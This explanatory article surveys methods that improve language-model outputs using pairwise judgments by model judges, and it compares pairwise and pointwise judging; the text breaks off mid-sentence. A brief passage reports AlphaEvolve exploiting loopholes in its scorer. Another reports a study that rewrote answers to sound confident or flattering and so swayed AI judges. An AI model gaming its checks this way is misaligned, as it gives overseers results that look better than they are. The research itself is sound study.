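# Improving language-model outputs with pairwise preferences alone, without rewards, labels or a task scorer

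## What does it mean to improve an output using preferences alone?

Preference-guided search improves a language model's outputs without retraining the model. A program has the model produce several versions of an output, has a model pick the better of two versions, and uses these choices to decide which versions to keep and build on. Most earlier searches of this kind need a score for every version, such as the share of tests it passes, but preference-guided methods use comparisons instead. Researchers have tried them, mostly in 2025 and 2026, on drawings, mathematics problems, computer programs and the prompts that instruct other models.

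A drawing task illustrates the procedure. In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) had language models draw a unicorn by writing SVG, a text format in which code describes shapes. No formula measures how good a unicorn looks. A model first produces a drawing from the task description alone, and this becomes the current best. A model then writes a revised version, and a program renders both versions as images. GPT-5-mini, which can read images, picks the better picture and adds a short comment, such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body". If the new drawing wins, it replaces the current best. If it loses, the search drops the drawing but keeps the comment, and the next revision starts from the current best and all the comments to date. A model's choice can depend on which picture it sees first, so Lee and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only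 when the two verdicts agreed.

Each drawing in this loop is a *candidate*, one possible output under consideration. The *generator* is the model that writes candidates, and the *judge* is the model that picks between two of them. One model can do both jobs under different prompts. The judge's verdict is a *pairwise preference*: it puts one candidate above another and leaves open how good either one is. (The unicorn judge also comments on the pictures. Stricter versions of the method use the bare verdict.)

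A judge could instead rate one drawing by itself, giving it seven out of ten. That number is a *pointwise score*. A *scalar reward* is also one number for one candidate, but it comes from outside the search, for example from a program that runs tests or from an answer key.

All these signals stand in for the quality that the search is trying to raise. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, a search method for mathematics and programming problems, write this quality as a function f that assigns a value f(y) to every possible candidate y. The goal is the candidate with the highest value:

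y* = argmax f(y)

They assume that f has a definite value for every candidate, but the search never observes it, so it is called *latent utility*. In some tasks f takes many values. One puzzle asks for true-or-false settings that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible, and there f(y) is the number of satisfied clauses. In other tasks, f(y) is either 1 or 0, as when a proof either establishes its theorem or fails to. This case is called *binary correctness*. The assumption of one true quality is harder to justify for the unicorn. Lee and colleagues wrote judge prompts for several styles, from ink wash to stained glass, and each favours a different picture, so latent utility in that task can only mean quality by a stated taste.

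### Searching with a score

The best-known searches of this kind use scalar rewards. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs each candidate and returns one or more numbers to maximise. In a search for the largest graph with a certain property, for example, the function runs the candidate program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. In each round, the system draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database and prompts a language model with them and their scores to produce an edit. It applies the edit, then scores and stores the new program, so that later prompts can include strong programs. If code cannot measure a quality,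 such as a program's simplicity, the system can have a language model grade it and include the grade among the scores. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 method requires.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to prompts. GEPA runs the current prompt on a small batch of training examples. For each result, a feedback function returns a score and text such as an error message or a list of unmet requirements. A language model reads the record of the run, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA takes the prompts with the top score on at least one validation example, removes any that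 another prompt dominates, and favours those that lead on the most examples. This retains prompts that are mediocre on average but handle some cases unusually well. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with about six times as many trial runs.

Both methods need a scorer that can run automatically and often. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out tasks that require manual experiments. GEPA's metric also has to score every output between 0 and 1, so it needs a correct answer, a rubric or a set of unit tests for each example.

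The scores also have to distinguish smaller misses from larger ones, so that a search can make gradual progress. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it did best with a smooth score. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. An obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, is the same for a near miss and a wide miss. A continuous score based on distances made the search faster and more successful.

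Reports differ on how long it takes to build a good scorer. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that steered the system towards valid solutions. The two accounts measure different things, since a first working score may take an afternoon, but one that leads the system where its designer wants can take much longer.

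### Three ways to lack a usable score

Karlekar and colleagues motivate their method by pointing to scores that are "unavailable, too sparse, or unreliable". These are separate problems, and each requires the judge to do something different.

Some tasks, such as the unicorn and fiction, have no scorer. *StorySpark* (2026), for example, searches for story premises, and no program can compute whether a premise is any good, so a model or person has to judge. That judgment doesn't have to be a comparison. StorySpark steers its search with pointwise scores, which take little enough compute to repeat many times, and uses pairwise comparisons to validate the final premises. A task can also lack a scorer because labelled examples cost too much. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, point out that labelling one example can cost more than running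 the system being improved. A few examples of good and bad work may be easy to collect, but a reliable scorer would need far more.

Other tasks have a trustworthy scorer that returns only pass or fail, such as a proof checker. If the first hundred proofs fail, all of them score zero, and the scores give no reason to build on one rather than another. The checker is still valuable, since a program can keep sampling until a proof passes, but a judge would have to rank the failures. Under binary correctness, f is zero for every failure, so the ranking has to reflect something else, such as how much of a faulty proof a later attempt could reuse.

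Multiple-choice questions add a complication because their scorer is the answer key. Karlekar and colleagues used four-option mathematics questions from the MathBench benchmark, where feedback on an answer amounts to revealing the solution. When they ran GEPA for comparison, they therefore gave it separate labelled questions to learn from.

Even an available, detailed scorer can be wrong. The programming problems in the Duel-Evolve experiments came with one to four public tests each, but a hidden set of up to 100 tests decided whether a solution counted as correct, so a program could pass every public test and still fail. Search makes such gaps worse because it favors whatever scores well. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the scorer checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.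 Others came from queries to cheap, unreliable language models, so a language model used in place of the scorer could be exploited too.

Faulty scorers can also make a search method look better than it is. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. They removed the gains that came from exploiting the scorer and gave plain repeated sampling the same budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The evolutionary methods then led by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and method. That figure reflects both corrections, so it does not isolate the effect of the exploits. Replacing a faulty scorer with a judge helps only if the judge makes fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are harder for a search to exploit.

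### From paired comparisons to preference-guided search

Comparing things two at a time is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a method for turning such comparisons into measurements. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that many current methods use. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the stronger of two items is more likely to win. A statistician can estimate the strengths from a record of wins and losses. In 2009 Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims, who worked on search engines, studied which pair to compare next. This became the study of dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best option when each trial shows only which of two options won.

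Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used comparisons to train neural networks that learn by trial and error. People chose between two short segments of a system's behaviour, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this type, describes how the reward model assigns a number to each step of a segment and adds the numbers up. The model treats the segment with the larger total as more likely to be chosen, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. However, the comparisons served only to build a reward, which training then maximised in the usual way.

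Liu and colleagues describe two lines of work from 2022 and 2023 in which language models compared outputs in place of people. Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from AI feedback kept the training procedure but replaced people's preferences with a model's, with results of comparable quality. Research on language models as judges, including the 2023 work on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, found that models agree closely with people on pairwise comparisons without extra training for the role.

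In late 2025, researchers began using a model's comparisons to steer a search directly, without a training step. Feedback Descent did this for drawings, Duel-Evolve for individual mathematics and programming problems, and Liu and colleagues for prompts and programs that have to work on many inputs. *WATERFALL* (November 2026) does it for candidates that produce behaviour over time. Its judge sees sampled frames from two candidates' trial runs and picks a winner without access to rewards or success rates. A tournament of up to five rounds then ranks the candidates.

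### What "reward-free" does not mean

Researchers describe several of these methods as reward-free, meaning that no scalar reward guides the search. Someone still has to define a good output, usually in the judge's prompt. One judge of unicorn drawings uses a detailed anatomical rubric: the neck should be about one and a half times as long as the head, the horn should be at the centre of the frontal bone, and oversized eyes count against a drawing. For mathematics, Karlekar and colleagues ask the judge for the candidate with the most convincing reasoning and final answer, which is close to asking for the correct one but not the same. Their judge for programs follows seven criteria in order of priority, starting with whether the program can run at all. It also receives each program's public test results as text, so it has some outside evidence. Criteria like these are probably easier to write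 than a scoring program because nobody has to turn them into numbers, but writing them takes the same knowledge of the task.

A method built on comparisons may still rely on a scorer. In *Feedback Descent*, only the drawing task relies on a language model's preferences. In the molecule experiments, software estimates how strongly each candidate binds to a protein and how much it resembles a drug, then combines the two estimates into one score. In the prompt experiments, accuracy on labelled examples guides the search. The molecule and prompt results are evidence about the value of written feedback, but they provide little evidence about searching without a score.

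Checking whether a search worked is separate from running it, and normally takes labels. Karlekar and colleagues used correct answers and hidden tests only after their search, to measure accuracy. The unicorn drawing task has no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues reported how often their search's drawings won further comparisons judged by a model. A high win rate means the drawings fit the rubric as a model applies it, but people might choose differently.

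Labels can also determine which result is published, even when the search doesn't use them. Liu and colleagues tested a variant called Soft Elo that evolves a prompt without using rewards. But they report test scores for whichever version did best on a validation set of 12 to 30 labelled examples. Someone without labels would have to rely on the judge's ranking instead, which might put a different version first.

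## Is judging two answers easier than producing a good one?

Preference-guided search works only if the judge can recognise a better candidate than the generator usually writes. Karlekar and colleagues use one model for both jobs, on the grounds that comparisons are often easier to get than scores. Everyday experience suggests that judging can be easier than producing, since many people who cannot draw can tell which of two drawings is better. But the argument for easy judging differs depending on whether the judge is reading the result of a mechanical check, looking at a finished object, or working through a problem to find out which answer is right.

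### Solutions that a program can check

Some solutions are hard to find and easy to check. In the puzzle of true-or-false settings, the number of possible settings doubles with each variable, but checking whether one proposal satisfies every clause takes a single pass through the clauses. The proposal is a *certificate*, which lets anyone confirm the answer without repeating the search. Comparing two imperfect proposals is also easy, because a program can count the clauses each one satisfies. Confirming that a proposal is the best possible can be much harder, but comparing two proposals doesn't require it.

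A formal proof is another certificate, written in a language that a proof checker can verify mechanically. *FormalProofBench* (2026) tested a range of models on graduate-level theorems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced verified proofs for 33.5% of the problems and took over an hour per problem on average. Later models are stronger, but the checking procedure is the same however hard the proof was to find.

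These cases show most clearly that checking an answer can be easier than finding one, but they give the least support for using a language model as judge. The program checks proofs more reliably than the model does, so the judge only has failed proofs left to rank, and those have no certificate to inspect.

### Qualities that show on inspection

The unicorn drawings fit the premise better. The generator has to predict how its code will look when rendered. The judge gets the rendered picture, so it doesn't have to work out what the code draws, and a detached leg is obvious.

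Judges seem to notice much the same qualities in written answers, such as detail and tone, but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 separate attributes. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute, excluding two models whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the responses. For one pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, yet all 19 found the same answer more specific. Seven people who compared 23 selected pairs showed a similar pattern, with 62.1% agreement overall and 92.3% on attributes.

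Correctness is an exception. Judges who chose different winners still agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. Random verdicts would agree about half the time. So models disagree most on some of the questions that have a definite answer. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since judges can make the same mistake.

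### Answers that have to be worked out again

Suppose a problem asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). One candidate answer is 0 and the other is 3. Neither number looks more correct, so the judge has to work out the area, just as the generator had to. If the candidates include working, the judge can look for a faulty step instead, which may take less effort than devising the solution.

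A *mixed pair*, like this one, has one correct and one incorrect candidate. *Mixed-pair accuracy* is the fraction of these pairs in which the judge picks the correct one, and guessing gives 0.5. Mixed pairs are the natural test of a judge because its choice between two correct or two incorrect answers doesn't show whether it recognises correctness.

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, measured something very close to this. Their method searches for good prompts by comparing the outputs that different prompts produce. When two prompts led to different answers, they counted how often the judge, which saw the reasoning as well as the answers, chose the correct one. They used three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. In Geometric, the model identifies the shape that a piece of SVG code draws. In Tracking-7, it follows seven objects through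 a series of swaps, and in Web of Lies, it works out whether the last person in a chain of accusations tells the truth.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B answering | Llama 3.3 70B judging | Claude 4.5 Sonnet judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Tracking-7 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Web of Lies | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

The first column gives Llama's accuracy on each task without a special prompt. Web of Lies has only two possible answers, so two differing answers always form a mixed pair, one right and one wrong. In the other tasks, both answers can be wrong, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing only if those pairs are excluded.

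Llama's judging figures are higher than its answering figures on all three tasks, but this alone doesn't show that judging is easier. The judge chooses between two answers, while the solver of a Tracking-7 problem chooses among seven. A simple calculation allows for the difference. Suppose the judge just solves the problem again, picks the candidate that matches its own answer, and guesses if neither does. Let p be the chance that it reaches the correct answer, and q the chance that it reaches the particular wrong answer in the pair. Then:

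mixed-pair accuracy = p + (1 − p − q)/2 = (1 + p − q)/2

On Tracking-7, p is about 0.5. If Llama's mistakes fall evenly on the six wrong options, q is about 0.08, and the formula gives 0.71 for a judge with no skill at checking answers. Llama reached 0.89. On Web of Lies, the formula gives 0.77 and Llama reached 0.85. These estimates are rough, because questions on which two prompts disagree are probably harder than average. Correcting for that would lower the estimates and widen Llama's lead over them. Reading the candidates' reasoning probably helped, because a judge can follow the swaps in a Tracking-7 answer one at a time and find the mistake.

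The Geometric task showed the opposite result. If mistakes were evenly scattered, a judge that re-solved the problem would score roughly 0.7, but Llama scored 0.59. The judge in this task reads drawing code as text, without the rendered images that make unicorns easy to compare.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

An early study of language-model judges, the 2023 paper that introduced a set of test conversations called MT-Bench, found that they struggled with mathematics, reasoning and code. The study's remedy was to show the judge a reference answer written by a model. For the triangle problem, which comes from MT-Bench, the model's reference gave the area as 0, when the correct answer is 3.

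In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning references in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. They corrected these and added 160 new business and finance questions with reference answers by human experts. Six models answered the questions, and analysts with finance degrees marked the responses, which produced 604 mixed pairs. Five of the models then judged each pair in both orders, with a majority vote over five attempts for each order. If the two orders gave different winners, the result counted as a tie.

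The researchers measured agreement with the human markers by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = 1 − (1 − p₀)/(1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o's results depended heavily on whether it had answered the question correctly itself:

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly |
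| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| A human expert's answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The figures for questions it got wrong have wide margins of 0.10 to 0.17 either way, but Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern. Without a reference, its kappa was 0.48 on questions it could answer and 0.27 on the rest.

In the middle row, GPT-4o wrote its own reference answers, and its overall kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.64. All of the gain came from questions it could already answer. On the others, it was grading against a wrong reference, and its estimated agreement fell. The average can therefore mislead, because those are the questions on which a search most needs help. Whether a reference is correct seems to matter much more than who wrote it, since GPT-4o's references worked about as well as the experts' once people had verified them.

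### Why a model repeats its own mistakes

A model that misreads a question or believes a false fact is likely to repeat the mistake when it judges. If its errors are spread across many different answers, q in the formula above is small and re-solving still favours the correct candidate. If the model reaches one wrong answer more often than the right one, q exceeds p and accuracy falls below 0.5. Extra votes then make the result worse, because they remove random noise but not the repeated mistake.

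*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on difficult questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. It contains 350 mixed pairs, each with one right and one wrong GPT-4o answer, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts contradict each other. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would therefore score 25%, compared with 50% on ordinary mixed-pair accuracy. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when simply asked for a preference and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first.

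The same researchers also asked models to solve the same questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. Two other models also had similar scores on both tasks, although Gemini 1.5 Pro judged somewhat better than it solved. The strict scoring lowers the judging scores, but if judging were easy, the gap would have been much larger.

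To test how well a model judges its own answers, Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers but only 44.8% on pairs of its own. The new pairs were slightly harder overall, but GPT-4o's score fell by less than three points. Claude probably did worse because the pairs came from questions it answered unreliably, and it was similarly uncertain when judging the answers. Favouritism towards its own style cannot explain the drop, because Claude wrote both answers in every pair.

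### Would a stronger or different judge help?

Results on JudgeBench's two sets of pairs partly support using a different model as the judge. Claude beat GPT-4o by about eight points on pairs of answers written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o beat Claude by about nine points on Claude's pairs, but still scored only 53.9%. A different judge may avoid the generator's mistakes and still lack the knowledge to find the right answer.

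The same limit appears in specialist subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. Another language model graded the work, and its grades differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

When the judge has the correct answer, it hardly matters which model is judging. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro marked its own responses to 1,116 science questions against reference answers and accepted 504, while GPT-5.5 accepted 505 of the same responses. Using an independent judge made almost no difference because both models only had to compare each response with the reference answer. Preference-guided search is meant for tasks without reference answers, so the judge usually can't be given one.

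Stronger judges do much better. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge raised accuracy on Geometric from 0.59 to 0.87. The newest JudgeBench results are also far above those of 2024. Cao and colleagues report 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B, but only 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 59.7% for Llama-4-Scout. They tested on a quarter of the pairs, so one pair changes a score by more than a percentage point.

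Much of the improvement seems to come from reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar effect in a task where judges rated 16 responses to each prompt and succeeded if the top-rated one was correct. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 74.4% of prompts without extended reasoning and 91.2% with it. The judges scored each response separately instead of comparing pairs, but they still had to recognise a correct answer.

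Quick verdicts are still unreliable, partly because they can depend on which answer comes first. On one benchmark in the same paper, Haiku 5.5, answering in a single call, chose correctly 69.9% of the time on average over the two orders, but its choice changed on 29.3% of pairs when the order changed. If each of those changes gives one right and one wrong verdict, Haiku was right in both orders on only about 55% of pairs.

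High scores on JudgeBench show that judges have improved, but not that judging is easier than solving. The pairs came from questions that GPT-4o answered unreliably, and current models can probably answer many of them correctly. A fair test of a current model would use questions that the model itself answers unreliably, as Tan and colleagues did with Claude.

The case for a stronger judge is weaker when the goal is one correct answer. If the judge has to solve the problem in order to compare answers, it could supply the solution itself. A stronger judge makes more sense if the result will be reused. Wu and colleagues suggest paying for an expensive judge while searching for a prompt, then running the finished prompt on a cheaper model. No stronger judge is available for the outputs of the strongest model.

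Training is another way to get a better judge, but the results are mixed. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that models trained as judges did not consistently beat general ones, and that most favoured answers in certain positions. Tan and colleagues had more success with reward models, which are trained to score each answer separately, so guessing would pick the correct one 50% of the time. One built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2B picked the correct answer in 59.4% of JudgeBench pairs. A model that small probably couldn't solve many of the questions, so it must have learned some signs of correctness without learning to produce correct answers. But its advantage over guessing was small, and four of the five reward models scored exactly 50% on coding.

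### Where the premise holds

All four models that Tan and colleagues tested were better at judging mathematics answers than at solving the problems, but the reverse was true for coding. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics questions and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly. In coding it solved 73.8% and judged 59.5%. The samples are small, with 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, but there is a plausible explanation. A reader can find a false step in written mathematics by checking each line, whereas a bug may show up only when the program runs on an unusual input, and these judges could not run the programs.

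The premise therefore holds best when a candidate comes with evidence that is easier to check than the solution was to find. Examples are a rendered image and a derivation in short, explicit steps. For code, the judge can be given test results, as in Karlekar and colleagues' programming experiments, but these help only with the cases the tests cover. A bare answer to a factual question comes with no such evidence, so unless the judge can look the fact up, its verdict is little more reliable than its own attempt at the question.

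## Why ask the judge for a comparison instead of a score?

The usual reason to ask a judge to compare candidates instead of scoring them is *calibration*. A score of seven out of ten is useful only if it means the same thing each time the judge gives it. Scoring often takes fewer judgments, though, since 16 candidates need only 16 scores but form 120 pairs.

### Scores need a common scale

The judge scores each candidate in a separate call, with no record of its earlier scores, so it may be stricter in one call than in the next. Suppose the score for candidate i is its quality as the judge sees it, uᵢ, plus an error eᵢ that reflects how lenient the judge is in that call. The difference between two scores is then:

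(uᵢ + eᵢ) − (uⱼ + eⱼ) = (uᵢ − uⱼ) + (eᵢ − eⱼ)

When a judge scores candidates separately, errors in the scores can reverse the order of two candidates that are close in quality. In a comparison, the judge sees both candidates in one call, so it can use each as a reference point for the other and apply the same standard to both. These errors then largely cancel.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose among their own solutions, found that separate scores also tend to bunch at the top of the scale. In one programming problem, a program must match each group with the first element in a list that divides the group's size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct, and rated each from 1 to 10 for correctness. Twelve solutions got a 10, but only three of those were correct, the same proportion as among all 16. The system broke the tie by taking the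 lowest-numbered one, which was too slow on large inputs. When the same model compared solutions in pairs, a faster, correct program came first.

Rescaling the scores afterwards doesn't fix this, because a rule that turns every 10 into an 8 leaves the same twelve solutions tied. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model's scores to match the overall distribution of human scores. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on a set of stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on a set of summaries. They concluded that models and people score by different criteria, and not just with different generosity.

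### What ties hide

A judge can give two answers the same score even when it can tell which is better. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, the two scores were equal 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the same pairs directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although one answer was better according to the reference labels. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly and picked a winner, its choice matched the labels 78.5% of the time.

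*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests the narrower question of whether judges can tell when a reply makes appropriate use of what an assistant knows about its user. When judges scored replies from 1 to 5, the better reply came out ahead in 63.0% of 403 pairs and tied in 35.9%, while comparisons were right 89.0% of the time. Most of that gap comes from the ties. The scores put the wrong reply ahead in only about 1% of pairs, and breaking ties at random would raise their accuracy to about 81%.

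Different judges also agree more when they compare. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied judges that rank whole models over many questions, and calculated the highest reliability one judge could reach with unlimited questions:

ceiling = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

Here σ²ₛ is the variation between the models being ranked, and σ²ₛⱼ is the variation from particular judges favouring particular models. With scores from current judges, the ceiling was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions. With comparisons it was 0.986, although that estimate rests on only 11 models. These results are evidence about how consistent the judgments are, but they don't show whether the judgments are accurate.

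### V1-Infer against separate scores

Singh and colleagues tested both formats on problems with right and wrong answers. Models usually wrote 16 candidates per problem and then judged their own work. In the pointwise version, the model rated each candidate separately from 1 to 10, and the highest-rated candidate won. In the pairwise version, V1-Infer, the model saw two candidates at a time, and an algorithm chose which pairs to compare.

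| Benchmark | Model | Separate scores | V1-Infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeContests | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

CodeContests has 165 programming problems, so the gain for GPT-OSS-20B amounts to 12 problems. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real issues from Python projects, and the model wrote eight candidate fixes for each. It judged them from the issue description and the code changes alone, without running any code. Always taking the first fix would have resolved 26.3% of the issues, so scoring improved on that by two percentage points and V1-Infer by seven.

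V1-Infer used more compute than pointwise scoring, making up to three comparisons per candidate instead of giving each one score. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods at the same number of calls. With 64 calls per problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks with comparisons and about 33% with scores. The pointwise version used its extra calls on more candidates, each scored once. It could instead have scored the same candidates several times and averaged the results. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so averaging might not have closed the gap.

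V1-Infer's judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10 in the same call, and the higher rating wins. A wider gap gives the win more weight, so 9 against 3 counts six times as much as 6 against 5. Since the judge still reports how much better one candidate is, the gain comes from seeing the candidates together, not from limiting the judge to a preference.

Wu and colleagues tested preferences alone. From a pool of 50 prompts for answering search-engine questions, they selected one prompt by comparisons and another by average score on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt selected by comparisons was better in seven of eight settings, covering two judge models and four types of question. Averaging scores over many questions should break most ties, so comparisons probably did better for another reason, such as the judge applying a steadier standard when comparing.

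### When comparison misleads

Seeing two candidates together draws a judge's attention to their differences, including irrelevant ones. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to sound more confident, more learned or more flattering, keeping the same content, mistakes included. The four open models they tested then reversed about 35% of their comparisons, while their scores reversed the order in only 9% of cases.

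Some of those reversals may be harmless because the two answers were almost equally good. Another of their experiments had a definite right answer, because one response followed all three formatting instructions in a prompt and the other broke at least one. When the faulty response sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the scores hardly changed.

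Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which both responses followed every instruction. Scores tied in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, even though the judges could answer "tie". GPT-5 also rarely declared ties in Landesberg's experiment, which was useful there because most of the answers did differ in quality. In Tripathi's pairs, the same tendency led judges to prefer one response when neither was better, often because of its tone.

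*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that whether comparison or scoring works better depends on the candidates. It tested judges on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and on deceptive pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Deceptive pairs, scores | Deceptive pairs, comparison |
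| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Part of this reversal may come from how they scored the answers. On the deceptive pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which produces fractions and few ties. On the ordinary pairs, they used the model's whole-number score. The loss from comparing on deceptive pairs was also much smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so stronger judges may be harder to distract.

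Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen that answer. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer separately, then pick a winner after seeing both assessments. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%. PREPAIR also takes an extra call for each candidate, although a search can reuse the assessments in later comparisons.

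Comparison can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. In the V1 experiments, scoring each fix separately selected a short, correct fix for a bug in Django, a Python web framework. Comparing fixes in pairs favoured a longer one that changed two files and broke something else, probably because it looked more thorough.

Landesberg's results conflict even within one paper. In the test on 7,000 pairs, comparisons captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and scores captured 21.1%. But scores did better in two smaller tests. On 40 prompts with four answers each, GPT-5's scores captured 79.8%, while comparing every pair captured 68.6% and used twice as many tokens. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's scores captured 26.2% and its comparisons 12.3%. The 40 prompts were probably not typical, because GPT-5's scores captured only 21.0% when choosing among four answers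 in the main test of 5,000 prompts.

### Position bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position. In Anand's experiment, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first, and for one model the gap was 25 points. The direction of the bias varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

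A judge that favors neither position overall can still change its verdicts when the two outputs are swapped, because shifts toward the first and toward the second can cancel out. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which has judges compare replies that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and the best did so 24.4% of the time. *FiRE* (2026) found a similar rate for English-to-Chinese translations. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate ranged from 25% to 76% among three smaller models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), which had judges rank texts by how easily students could understand them, found that most of the inconsistency was on close pairs.

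Scoring each response separately avoids any effect from the order of the candidates, but the scores can still depend on the order of other parts of the prompt, such as the criteria in a scoring rubric. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order of the criteria instead of keeping it fixed changed GPT-OSS-120B's top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep the verdict only if the same candidate wins twice. If a judge changes its verdict on a fraction f of pairs, then:

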